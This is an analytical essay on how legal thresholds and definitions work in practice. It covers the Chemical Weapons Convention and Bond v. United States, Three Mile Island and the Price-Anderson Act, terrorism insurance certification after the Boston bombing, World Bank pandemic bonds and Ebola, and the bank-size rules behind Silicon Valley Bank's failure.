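The treaty provides a hard route and an easier route for making changes. An amendment to the main text, including Article II, needs a special conference, which a third of the members must support. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, nobody may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. The easier route covers the schedules. US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments* sets out the steps:

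1. A member state sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change passes without a vote.
4. If any state objects, the full conference decides at its next session.
5. An approved change normally takes effect for every member 180 days after the director-general announces it.

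No state has to ratify a change of this kind, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms. The joint proposal took legal effect less than twenty months after it was submitted, even though Russia objected, so the procedure does not explain why the schedules went unchanged from 1997 to 2019.

Secrecy about the Novichoks is part of the explanation. The general purpose criterion probably contributed too, because it made updating the lists less urgent. Governments already had a complete ban, so longer lists would have added only declarations and inspections. To get them, governments would have had to argue with one another in public and perhaps impose new paperwork on their own companies. Before the 2019 vote, the US Commerce Department asked chemical and drug manufacturers how the proposed entries would affect them. The gain seemed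 worth the trouble only after a poisoning in an English city.

### *Bond v. United States*

Each member of the convention must also apply its prohibitions to private citizens through criminal law. Congress did this in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which closely follows the treaty's definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), the act was near the end of a spending bill of more than 900 pages. Senators worried about foreign inspectors in American factories and whether hostile countries would disarm, so they had attached pages of conditions to the treaty, but none concerned the criminal penalties.

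The penalties came before the Supreme Court in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who discovered that her husband had made another woman pregnant. Bond repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's car door handles, mailbox and front doorknob. The woman suffered one minor burn, on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, reserving her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

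Her conduct fits the words of the statute because the substances could cause the kinds of harm it describes and hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. An appeals court upheld the conviction, but called the prosecution a puzzling use of federal power and remarked that the definition turned "each kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" into a potential store of chemical weapons.

In June 2014 all nine justices agreed to overturn the conviction, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that the states handle most criminal law, so the Court expects a clear indication from Congress before it reads a federal statute as covering purely local crimes. Courts normally use a presumption like this to settle an ambiguity, and the words of the definition are not obviously ambiguous. Roberts found the ambiguity in the mismatch between a very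 broad definition and the term it defines, since people do not ordinarily call an irritant on a doorknob a chemical weapon. He added that the broad reading would have serious consequences, and that a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism did not seem to require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". He left prosecutors free to use the statute against assassinations, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering.

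Justice Antonin Scalia replied that it was "clear beyond doubt" that the statute covered what Bond did, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined him on this point. Scalia accused the majority of rewriting the statute and leaving nobody able to tell exactly what it prohibited. He would have ruled for Bond on constitutional grounds instead. He argued that the power to make treaties does not give Congress the power to implement them, so a law that carries out a treaty must rest on some other constitutional power.

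On the wording alone, Scalia has the stronger argument. Legislatures usually define a term in a statute to replace its ordinary meaning, and Congress had defined this one. The majority's reading suits the treaty's purpose better, but it gives little guidance for cases more serious than Bond's and less serious than terrorism. For example, it is hard to tell from the opinion whether poisoning the coffee machine in an office of twelve people is a federal chemical weapons crime.

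The same definition causes much less trouble between governments. The OPCW has no reason to pursue a marital dispute, and a government gains little by accusing another of a trivial violation. A federal prosecutor, by contrast, can threaten a defendant with a chemical weapons charge in a case that would otherwise be a local assault. A prosecutor who charged an ordinary fentanyl dealer with using a chemical weapon would still have to overcome *Bond*. The decision might protect the dealer less than it protected Bond, because federal law already punishes drug dealing heavily, which weakens the argument that the crime is a local matter.

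### The law-enforcement exception

The fourth permitted purpose, which lets police use tear gas, has caused the longest dispute about the definition. Under the treaty, tear gas is a riot control agent, meaning an unlisted chemical that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Armies may not use these agents as a method of warfare, so a government may lawfully fire tear gas at its own rioters but not at enemy soldiers.

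The treaty is less clear on whether police may use anything stronger. Its exception for law enforcement "including" riot control suggests that other uses are allowed too, but the treaty does not define law enforcement. CBW Events notes that such ambiguities were deliberate, because negotiators needed them to reach consensus on the whole text.

The Moscow theatre siege of 2002 raised this question in practice. Most people would call ending a hostage-taking a law-enforcement purpose, so a defender of the operation could argue that the treaty permitted the fentanyl-type aerosol used there. The best reply relies on the condition that a chemical's type and quantity be consistent with the permitted purpose. The aerosol killed more than 120 hostages, so it was arguably the wrong type of chemical for a rescue.

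The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board gave this reply some support. In 2003 it thought it unlikely that anyone would find compounds of this kind "with a sufficient safety ratio". In 2018 it explained why drugs that are safe in a hospital can be deadly as an aerosol. The dose spreads unevenly through a room, people react differently to the same dose, and a rescue needs the drug to work fast. Police pumping an aerosol into a theatre cannot monitor each person and adjust the dose as an anaesthetist would.

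Switzerland first raised the matter officially at a treaty review in 2008, and Australia and the United States later joined the effort. Thirteen years of discussion did not produce consensus, so in December 2021 Switzerland asked for a roll-call vote. The conference approved the proposal by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (OPCW, 2021) records the members' understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the brain and spinal cord is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The OPCW (2021) gave fentanyl and its relatives as examples of such chemicals.

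Opponents objected to the method as well as the result. According to Jakob, most of them called the decision a *de facto* amendment that illegally bypassed the treaty's amendment procedure. The method mattered because a single vote against would have defeated a formal amendment to Article II, and ten states voted against the decision. Supporters could answer that they had changed no words and had only agreed on how an existing condition applied. The treaty does allow the conference to take decisions on questions about the convention. Both positions are reasonable. Interpretation by majority vote keeps an old text usable, but it also lets 85 states settle an ambiguity that others may have relied on when they joined.

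Russia also complained that the decision did not specify the forbidden chemicals. According to TASS, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the OPCW that there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. This objection is weaker, because the decision does not affect those uses. A list of names would also have given governments a reason to look for a drug that was not on it.

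But the decision has limits. In a *Science* article excerpted in Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches*, Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando pointed out that the decision covers aerosols but not other means of delivery, such as dart guns. They also warned that the states that voted against it may not feel bound by it. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the decision but cautioned against reading it as permission for police to use other toxic chemicals as weapons.

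### Gaming and certainty under the two layers

The main advantage of putting a purpose test behind a list is that there is much less to gain from a small technical change. A government that designs an unlisted nerve agent avoids the Schedule 1 declarations, but the agent is still illegal as a weapon. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, a developer can stay outside the frontier duties by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations.

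Members can still gain from avoiding declarations. As Costanzi and Koblentz observed, they do not have to declare facilities they dismantled before the new entries took effect. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the Soviet Union's main chemical weapons research centre, where former Soviet scientists say they developed the Novichoks. Russia may have wanted to avoid declaring the site, but it had also recently finished destroying its declared stockpile, which offers an innocent explanation. The timing alone cannot show which explanation is right.

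Purposes can also be gamed. A government that wants to study incapacitating drugs for war has good reason to say the work is for the police, since the research looks much the same. ANI's *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (2021) quotes the US State Department making this argument for the 2021 decision, saying that countries could no longer hide offensive work "under the guise" of law enforcement. The decision makes that excuse harder to use by ruling out one purpose for one method of delivery. A laboratory can still describe its work as medical or protective, and outsiders then have to judge whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit that purpose.

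The general purpose test creates little uncertainty for most businesses. Every year, chemical companies look up their products, weigh their output and file the right form. The uncertainty mainly affects people whose purposes are in dispute. After the Moscow siege, the convention's members took nineteen years to vote on whether police may use the kind of aerosol used there, and Bond's lawyers had to go to the Supreme Court twice. This uncertainty may be tolerable because such uses come up so rarely.

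A purpose test also needs someone who can investigate. In October 2021 Britain, acting for 45 states, formally asked Russia to explain the Navalny poisoning under a procedure that gives a government ten days to answer. Russia replied with questions for Britain, Germany, France, Sweden and the OPCW's own staff. By the end of 2021 no OPCW team had gone to Russia to investigate.

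## Disasters that did not meet the legal trigger: Three Mile Island, Boston and Ebola

Someone must investigate before a state can be found to have broken the ban on chemical weapons, and definitions meant to help victims have the same weakness. Some laws and contracts promise easier lawsuits, federal backing for insurers or emergency money once an event reaches a stated level of harm. The partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Boston Marathon bombing and the second-deadliest Ebola outbreak on record each did not meet such a trigger.

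### What an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" unlocks

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs claims against the US nuclear industry. It caps the industry's liability for a single accident and arranges the funds in advance. In 1979, $560 million was available from private insurers, electric utilities and the federal government. People living near a damaged plant still had to sue under state law, and they might have to prove that the operator had been negligent. Negligence is hard for an outsider to prove because the operator holds the records and employs most of the people who understand them.

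In 1966 Congress made it easier to claim compensation after the worst nuclear accidents. If the federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, determines that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator and other defendants lose some of their usual defences. According to the Commission's *Determination* (1980), claimants do not have to prove negligence, defendants cannot argue that a claimant contributed to the injury, and claimants have longer to sue. The Commission compared the result to a no-fault scheme, although claimants must still prove what they lost and that the accident caused it. Operators agree to these waivers beforehand, in their insurance policies and their indemnity agreements with the government. Meeting this legal definition therefore helps the injured, whereas meeting the definition in the proposed liability shields for AI developers would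 protect the company.

The statute requires both a substantial release of radioactive material or radiation beyond the plant's site and substantial damage offsite. It leaves the Commission to decide what "substantial" means. eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* reproduces the Commission's criteria, which date from 1968.

An accident can meet Criterion I, the release test, if someone offsite received or could have received a dose of more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 60 rem to the skin, or 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ. A rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for its effect on the body, and the average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year, including medical scans. An accident at a plant can also meet the test by contaminating at least 100 square metres of offsite property to a set level. For beta or gamma radiation on land that the operator does not own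 or lease, that level is 4 millirads an hour. A millirad is a thousandth of a rad, a unit of absorbed radiation.

Criterion II, the damage test, requires any one of these:

- within 30 days, five or more people offsite die or go to hospital, with objective clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material;
- one person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage offsite, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million;
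- at least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more in damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

The Commission can count damage that will probably occur as well as damage that already has. It can also count financial losses from protective measures, which seem to include evacuation.

The drafters wanted the release test to confirm that something exceptional had happened. They believed its levels were low enough that an accident was "extremely unlikely" to cause the required damage without exceeding them. They assumed that a nuclear accident does its harm by releasing radiation that injures people and ruins property, but Three Mile Island did much of its harm in another way.

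### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The building around the reactor contained most of the radioactive material. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people fled the wider area. Shops and hotels lost trade, and many residents feared for their health for years.

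The Commission had to decide how much radiation somebody offsite "could have" received. Its staff put the highest dose to any real person at about 0.075 rem, less than a two-hundredth of the whole-body threshold. They also estimated upper limits on the doses to a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest, and these were between a twenty-fifth and a quarter of the dose thresholds. Their upper estimates of ground contamination were at most a sixth of the contamination limits.

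Lawyers for the residents proposed a still more extreme case, claiming that the thyroid dose would meet the threshold for a child who stayed downwind at the plant's boundary throughout the 43 days in which radioactive iodine escaped. The Commission refused to base its decision on a scenario so far from what had happened. That seems right, since almost any release can be made to look substantial if lawyers can invent the victim. But the dispute shows that applying a precise threshold can still require a lot of judgment. The Commission treated the thresholds as a guide, and would have accepted a reasonable estimate in the "tens of rems" even if it did not clearly exceed the figure.

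The Commission also had to decide when the accident ended. Its rule covers an event made up of "one or more related happenings", which is more guidance than the state AI laws give on the word "incident". The staff counted everything released between March 28 and May 9 and treated any later release as a separate event. The residents' lawyers wanted the Commission to delay a negative decision while the clean-up could still release more radiation. The Commission declined, partly because the court in Harrisburg needed to know whether the waivers applied.

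On April 16, 1980, the Commission determined that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, though it conceded that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance". It made no finding on Criterion II because the accident had already failed Criterion I. Residents were claiming damages for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business. The Commission thought these losses almost impossible to estimate before the litigation ended, and doubted that Congress had meant to count such losses when they were not caused by a substantial release.

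Twenty years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) reported that insurers had paid more than $70 million in damages and expenses, mostly because of the evacuation. That is more than fourteen times the $5 million threshold. Some of the money would not count as damage under the rule, but the accident very probably met Criterion II on cost alone. The residents lost because the statute also requires a large enough release, however great the economic harm.

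*Promise, Peril, and Procedure* (Dobbins, 2019) points out that the statute makes the Commission's decision "final and conclusive" and bars every court from reviewing it. Congress accepted this to get quick decisions, which are the main benefit of a numerical test, but the decision on Three Mile Island took more than a year. Delay favours the defendants, because under the rule an event counts as not extraordinary if the Commission makes no finding within 90 days of publishing a notice, unless it extends the time.

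### What the claimants lost

Residents received some money without the determination. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes adjusters advancing living expenses to evacuated families, who later returned several thousand unspent dollars. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. In all, they paid about $71 million, including litigation costs.

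People who claimed that radiation had made them ill did much worse. The Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation Cases Consolidated II* (1991) counts about 2,000 such plaintiffs, along with 72 tourist businesses suing over lost trade. Defendants moved cases from state to federal court, but the Third Circuit ruled that the Price-Anderson Act gave federal courts no jurisdiction over them, and the cases returned to state court. A finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence would have given federal courts jurisdiction from the start.

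The plaintiffs who filed late may have lost the most. Scirica (1996), writing for the same court, describes 42 plaintiffs who missed Pennsylvania's two-year deadline and sued in Mississippi, where the deadline was six years. A federal court in Pennsylvania took over their cases along with the others and dismissed their claims as too late, and the Third Circuit agreed. The waiver would have given each claimant three years from discovering the injury and its cause, so it might have saved some of these claims.

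For most of the others, the waiver would probably not have changed the result. In a 2002 opinion Judge Nygaard recalled that the plaintiffs chosen for the first trial had failed to establish even a basic case. Their main difficulty was proving that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses, and the waiver does not remove that burden. A finding in the plaintiffs' favour in 1980 would have spared them an argument about negligence and might have helped them in settlement talks. In December 2002 lawyers for 1,990 plaintiffs told the Associated Press, in *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*, that nothing more could be done.

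### How Congress and the Commission responded

A legislative history from the Department of Energy (2021) describes a 1983 bill that would have applied the waivers to every nuclear incident, regardless of severity. The bill did not pass. In 1988 Congress instead changed the law for victims of accidents below the threshold. It made clear that the costs of precautionary evacuations are covered, even if no nuclear incident turns out to have occurred. It also opened the federal courts to claims from any nuclear incident and applied this to the pending Three Mile Island cases. For accidents that do qualify, it removed the 20-year outer limit on bringing a claim, which matters because cancers can take decades to appear.

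Congress removed a different threshold by making nuclear indemnity mandatory for Energy Department contractors. The department had been granting it only after an official found a risk of at least $60 million in damage. Officials considered this "very distasteful" for political and public relations reasons, because it meant announcing that a government project could cause a disaster. An official who played down the danger could leave both the contractor and its neighbours without cover.

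The 1988 law may also have made the extraordinary-occurrence threshold more harmful to victims. State law supplies the rules for nuclear claims unless it conflicts with the federal scheme, and some states might hold a reactor operator liable without proof of negligence after an accident of any size. Dobbins thinks a defendant could now reasonably argue that such a rule conflicts with federal law, which removes the need to prove negligence only for extraordinary occurrences. If courts agreed, victims of smaller accidents in those states would lose the right to recover without proving negligence, because of a provision Congress wrote to help victims of large accidents.

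The Commission took much longer to respond. The consumer group Public Citizen and an affiliate petitioned it in July 1979 to change the criteria, and it proposed three alternatives in 1985. Two would have lowered the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5 and replaced dollar estimates with facts that officials can gather quickly, such as how many people had evacuated or lost their jobs. The third would have merged the two tests, so that a high enough radiation level would satisfy both. Ten commenters took a position on changing the criteria. Two state agencies supported it, and the other eight commenters opposed it. Those eight represented about 21 entities, most of them apparently from the nuclear industry.

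In October 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped the proposal and denied the petition. It had a good argument against merging the tests, because the statute plainly requires separate findings on release and damage. Its argument against the lower dose is weaker. It objected that 5 rem would not normally cause symptoms, so a release could count as substantial without causing any detectable injury. But the Commission warns repeatedly in its own rule that the release levels do not mark the point at which people get hurt, and the damage test is there to measure injury.

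The Commission also decided that the criteria being hard to apply was no reason to change them, and that experts could estimate the losses next time. An analyst quoted in Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) remarked sarcastically that residents with cancer would be comforted to hear the meltdown wasn't extraordinary. A law review article, *Abolishing the “Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence” Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, went further than the petition by arguing for removing the threshold.

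The dollar figures have not changed since 1968, although Congress indexed the industry's contributions to inflation in 1988. Five million dollars then would be roughly $45 million now, so the damage test has become far easier to meet. Inflation doesn't affect the dose test, which is measured in rems, so an accident like Three Mile Island would still fail it.

### The Boston bombing and the Treasury's discretion

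The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did decide whether Three Mile Island met the legal trigger. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, as it stood at the time of the Boston Marathon bombing, the official in charge could indefinitely postpone deciding whether an event qualified.

Congress passed the law because many insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001. It requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and in return the federal government shares the largest losses. The government pays only if the Secretary of the Treasury certifies an act as terrorism. In 2013 this also required the agreement of the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. The act had to be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with a few exceptions abroad), and form part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. Property and casualty insurance losses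 also had to exceed $5 million in total. As with the nuclear determination, no court can review the decision.

President Barack Obama called the Boston Marathon bombing an act of terror the next day, and prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, but the Treasury never certified the bombing as an act of terrorism. The insured losses that count toward the $5 million floor appear to have stayed below it. The bombs did limited damage to buildings, and most of the cost was medical. Health and life insurance losses do not count, so most of the harm to the more than 260 injured people was left out. A charitable fund for the victims paid out about $60 million within a few months.

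Certification would have hurt some businesses. Companies can decline terrorism cover to save money, and their policies then often exclude certified acts of terrorism. A restaurant near the finish line, for example, might have declined the cover and then had to close while police searched the street. If the Treasury had certified the bombing, the insurer could have used the exclusion to refuse to pay for the lost income. Without certification, that exclusion would not apply, and the restaurant could claim under its ordinary policy, subject to its other terms.

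Insurers had little to gain from certification either. The federal government would pay nothing unless losses across the industry exceeded $100 million, and even then each insurer had to bear a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. Certification would have let insurers reject some claims, but the sums were small, and turning away shopkeepers after a bombing would have looked terrible. Insurers might decide differently after a larger attack. If losses were $60 million, certification would still bring no federal money, but it would let insurers refuse customers who had declined terrorism cover.

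Businesses and insurers still wanted to know whether the bombing would be certified, but in 2013 the act set no deadline for that decision. When Congress renewed the program in January 2015, it ordered the Treasury to study the certification process and write rules that included a timeline. It also required the Treasury Secretary only to consult the other two officials, not to get their agreement, and replaced the Secretary of State with the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Treasury's rules, issued in December 2016, rely mainly on public notices during a review rather than a hard deadline for the decision. The notices should reduce uncertainty once a review begins, but the Secretary still has wide discretion over whether to begin one.

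### Pandemic bonds and the second country

The World Bank tried to remove almost all official discretion from its pandemic insurance. In 2014 Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone while donors were slow to send money, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. The Bank wanted a fund that would pay automatically in the next epidemic. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps.

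Investors in the bonds lent the Bank money for three years at interest rates 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a standard market rate. If a covered disease met the trigger, they would lose some or all of that money, which would go to the response in poor countries. Donors, chiefly Japan and Germany, helped to pay for the cover. Investors would not have accepted a trigger that the Bank could declare at will, because the Bank would have had an incentive to declare it. The contracts therefore relied on published case and death counts, which an outside modelling firm checked against the terms.

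For Ebola, the main conditions were these:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak;
- at least 250 people had died, counting only confirmed cases;
- at least 20 of the confirmed deaths were in a second country;
- the number of cases was still growing.

The payment would be $45 million at 250 deaths, $90 million at 750 and $150 million at 2,500.

In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country. It killed 2,287 people before it ended in June 2020. Deaths passed 250 within months, but Uganda recorded only a handful of cases, all in people who had travelled from Congo. The outbreak therefore never met the second-country condition, and the insurance paid nothing. An outbreak with about a ninth as many deaths could have qualified if it had killed 230 people in Congo and 20 in Uganda.

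Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemic threats at the World Bank, criticized the bonds in an August 2019 *Nature* article, "Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola". Her main objection was that the money would arrive too late. It does the most good at the start of an outbreak, when a small team can trace contacts and isolate the sick, but countries had to wait under the contracts until hundreds of people had died and the disease had crossed a border. She also objected to spending scarce aid money on generous returns for investors, and thought it would do more good in permanent public health services.

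The Bank replied that the insurance was meant for rare epidemics that crossed borders and threatened to become pandemics, not for every serious outbreak, and that a broader trigger would have cost more. The same facility had a separate cash fund with looser conditions, which gave about $60 million to fight Ebola in Congo. In July 2019 the Bank also announced up to $300 million in further support. This is a fair answer to the charge that it abandoned Congo, but it does not really answer Jonas's point about timing. The insurance was supposed to pay quickly, yet the useful early money came from the cash fund, where officials could use their judgment.

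The second-country condition makes some sense as a measure of pandemic risk. But it fits the 2014 epidemic, which crossed borders early, much better than it fits an outbreak in Congo, a country the size of Western Europe. A virus can travel hundreds of miles within Congo without counting as international, even though a much shorter journey between two small countries would count.

COVID-19 did meet the coronavirus trigger, but the contracts required a 12-week wait and evidence that cases were growing in the poorer countries they covered. The modelling firm confirmed the trigger in mid-April 2020, about eleven weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency and more than a month after it called the outbreak a pandemic. By then well over 100,000 people had died. The payout was about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each. In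 mid-2020 the Bank dropped its plans for a second round of bonds.

### Did a pandemic need "enormous numbers of deaths"?

The WHO had faced the opposite complaint in 2009, when critics accused it of declaring a pandemic over a disease that was too mild. A page on its website described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". That spring a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, was spreading quickly, but most patients recovered. In May, after a CNN reporter asked about the wording, the WHO removed it and called it a mistake. On June 11 it declared a pandemic.

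Critics, including some members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, suspected that the WHO had made it easier to declare a pandemic to suit vaccine makers. Several governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine once the WHO declared one. The WHO answered that its formal definition had never required severe illness. Its pandemic phases depended on how far a virus had spread, and the highest phase required sustained community outbreaks in more than one region of the world.

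The WHO was right about its formal rules, but it had published both descriptions, and governments and journalists understandably believed the one on its website. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for making the phase definitions needlessly complex and for not properly explaining the change to its website.

If the WHO had required proof of enormous numbers of deaths before declaring a pandemic, governments would have ordered vaccine long after most people had been exposed to the virus. Laboratories had confirmed only about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, when the WHO declared the pandemic over. Two years later, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

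## Bank size limits: what happened when a "systemic" threshold was raised

A trigger that counts deaths or losses can be met only after the harm has begun. Banking law relies more on a bank's total assets, which regulators can check beforehand. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the 2007–2009 financial crisis, imposed stricter supervision on every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion, failed in March 2023, and within two days officials had treated its failure as a systemic risk. In banking law, "systemic risk" means a risk to the whole financial system, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from powerful AI models.

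### Why $50 billion

During the crisis the US government rescued several large financial firms because it feared their collapse would bring down others. Creditors who expect a rescue have less reason to care how a firm uses their money, so Congress wanted such firms to meet higher standards than ordinary banks. The danger probably depends more on how complicated and interconnected a firm is than on its size, but size is much easier to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, from December 2017, calls size a potentially good proxy that costs little to administer.

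Few people thought a $50 billion bank was too big to fail. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), saw an advantage in setting the threshold that low, because one that covered only the largest banks would have looked like an official list of banks the government would rescue.

The Fed's stricter supervision had four main parts:

- annual stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, with limits on dividends if the bank would end up with too little capital;
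- liquidity rules, which require enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period of heavy withdrawals;
- "living wills", or plans for winding the bank down safely, some of which ran to tens of thousands of pages;
- risk management rules, including a chief risk officer.

### The argument over raising it

By mid-2017 the threshold covered nearly 40 companies, from JPMorgan Chase, with $2.6 trillion in assets, to CIT Group, with $50 billion. Critics said that size was a poor guide to which were dangerous. International regulators score banks on 12 indicators, including their links to other financial firms and their business abroad, and treat banks that score above 130 as systemically important worldwide. At the end of 2015 State Street scored 148 with $245 billion in assets, while Capital One scored 20 with $334 billion. The Congressional Research Service also found no natural gap in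 the data where a line could be drawn. These findings are a good argument against relying on assets alone, but they apply equally to a $250 billion threshold.

Critics also objected to the cost. A living will or a stress test requires much of the same work at any large bank, so banks just over the threshold bear the greatest expense relative to their size. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, called the threshold "a barrier to growth" that discouraged competition with the largest banks. Inflation and economic growth would also push more banks over a fixed dollar figure every year. Even some of the people who had created or administered the threshold wanted to raise it. Tarullo suggested $100 billion, and Barney Frank, the former congressman after whom the act is partly named, reportedly suggested $125 billion with automatic adjustment. Greg Becker,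 Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, had asked the Senate for a higher threshold in 2015, when his bank was approaching $50 billion.

Defenders of the lower line pointed out that the government had lost money on its crisis aid to CIT and Ally Financial, both mid-sized. The failure of such a bank could also cut off credit to a region or an industry. A run, in which frightened depositors all withdraw at once, can start at a mid-sized bank and spread to others with similar weaknesses. One precedent was Continental Illinois, which had about $40 billion in assets when it nearly collapsed in 1984. Officials protected all its depositors, partly because many smaller banks kept money there.

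The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018) explains that the 2018 law automatically kept banks above $250 billion under the stricter regime, along with the most globally important banks of any size. Banks between $50 billion and $100 billion left the regime almost entirely. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion still faced the Fed's stress tests, and the Fed could apply other parts of the regime to them. In 2019 it chose fairly light requirements for most of them. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Banking Agencies Finalize Tailoring of Enhanced Prudential Standards* reports that regulators also declined to index the thresholds they controlled because they thought indexing would add complexity and uncertainty.

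### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. It grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. About 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so most of its customers' money was at risk if the bank failed.

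On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

A 1991 law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can mean losses for uninsured depositors. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) describes the systemic risk exception to this rule. The Treasury Secretary can invoke it after consulting the President, if the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommend it in writing. The test is whether the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and no asset threshold applies. The FDIC's board voted unanimously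 for the exception on March 12 (FDIC, 2023). That evening the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that all Silicon Valley Bank depositors would have access to their money on Monday, and they gave the same protection to depositors at Signature Bank, which had failed that day (Treasury, Fed, and FDIC, 2023).

Before that weekend, the government had not treated either bank as systemically important (Quartz). Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, later wrote that the contagion had consequences "not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", meaning the 2019 rules (Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*). The rescue doesn't prove that the failure would otherwise have caused a crisis. But First Republic, another bank with less than $250 billion in assets, also suffered a run that month and failed on May 1, even with the guarantees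 in place elsewhere.

### How much the rule changes mattered

The Fed published a review of the failure in April 2023, under Barr. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the review attributed the failure first to the bank's managers and directors, who had removed protection against rising interest rates. The bank had also failed its own liquidity tests. When its internal measures showed too much risk, the bank changed the assumptions behind them, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. The bank was gaming its own limits rather than a legal threshold.

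The review also blamed supervisors, who rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. They found problems with its handling of interest rates in three successive annual examinations, but issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They were still in the process of downgrading the bank when it failed.

The review's last criticism was of the 2018 law and the Fed's response to it, which had weakened the rules and made supervisors less assertive. The Federal Reserve estimated how the bank would have fared without the changes:

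| Requirement | Rules in force in March 2023 | Rules without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress | Not yet required under the standard formula | 100 percent required; the bank had about 83 percent in February 2023 |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of capital, giving a ratio of 12.1 percent | Counted, giving a ratio of 10.4 percent |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
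| Bank's own liquidity tests | Quarterly | Monthly |

To meet the old liquidity rule in February, the bank would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets, a serious shortfall but only about a third of what customers withdrew on March 9. The lower capital ratio would still have been comfortably above the basic minimum. Earlier stress tests might have drawn attention to the bank, but the Fed's 2022 test assumed a recession with falling interest rates, and this bank's problem was rising rates. The liquidity and capital figures support the review's cautious conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

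They also suggest that another change mattered more than the move from $50 billion to $250 billion. The full liquidity rule had applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank passed $10 billion in foreign exposure in 2020. It escaped the full rule because regulators had replaced the foreign-exposure test in 2019, though the new law did not require them to. This fits the view in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) that decisions by the Fed's own board made the failure possible. But the bank might have kept its foreign business smaller if the old test had remained.

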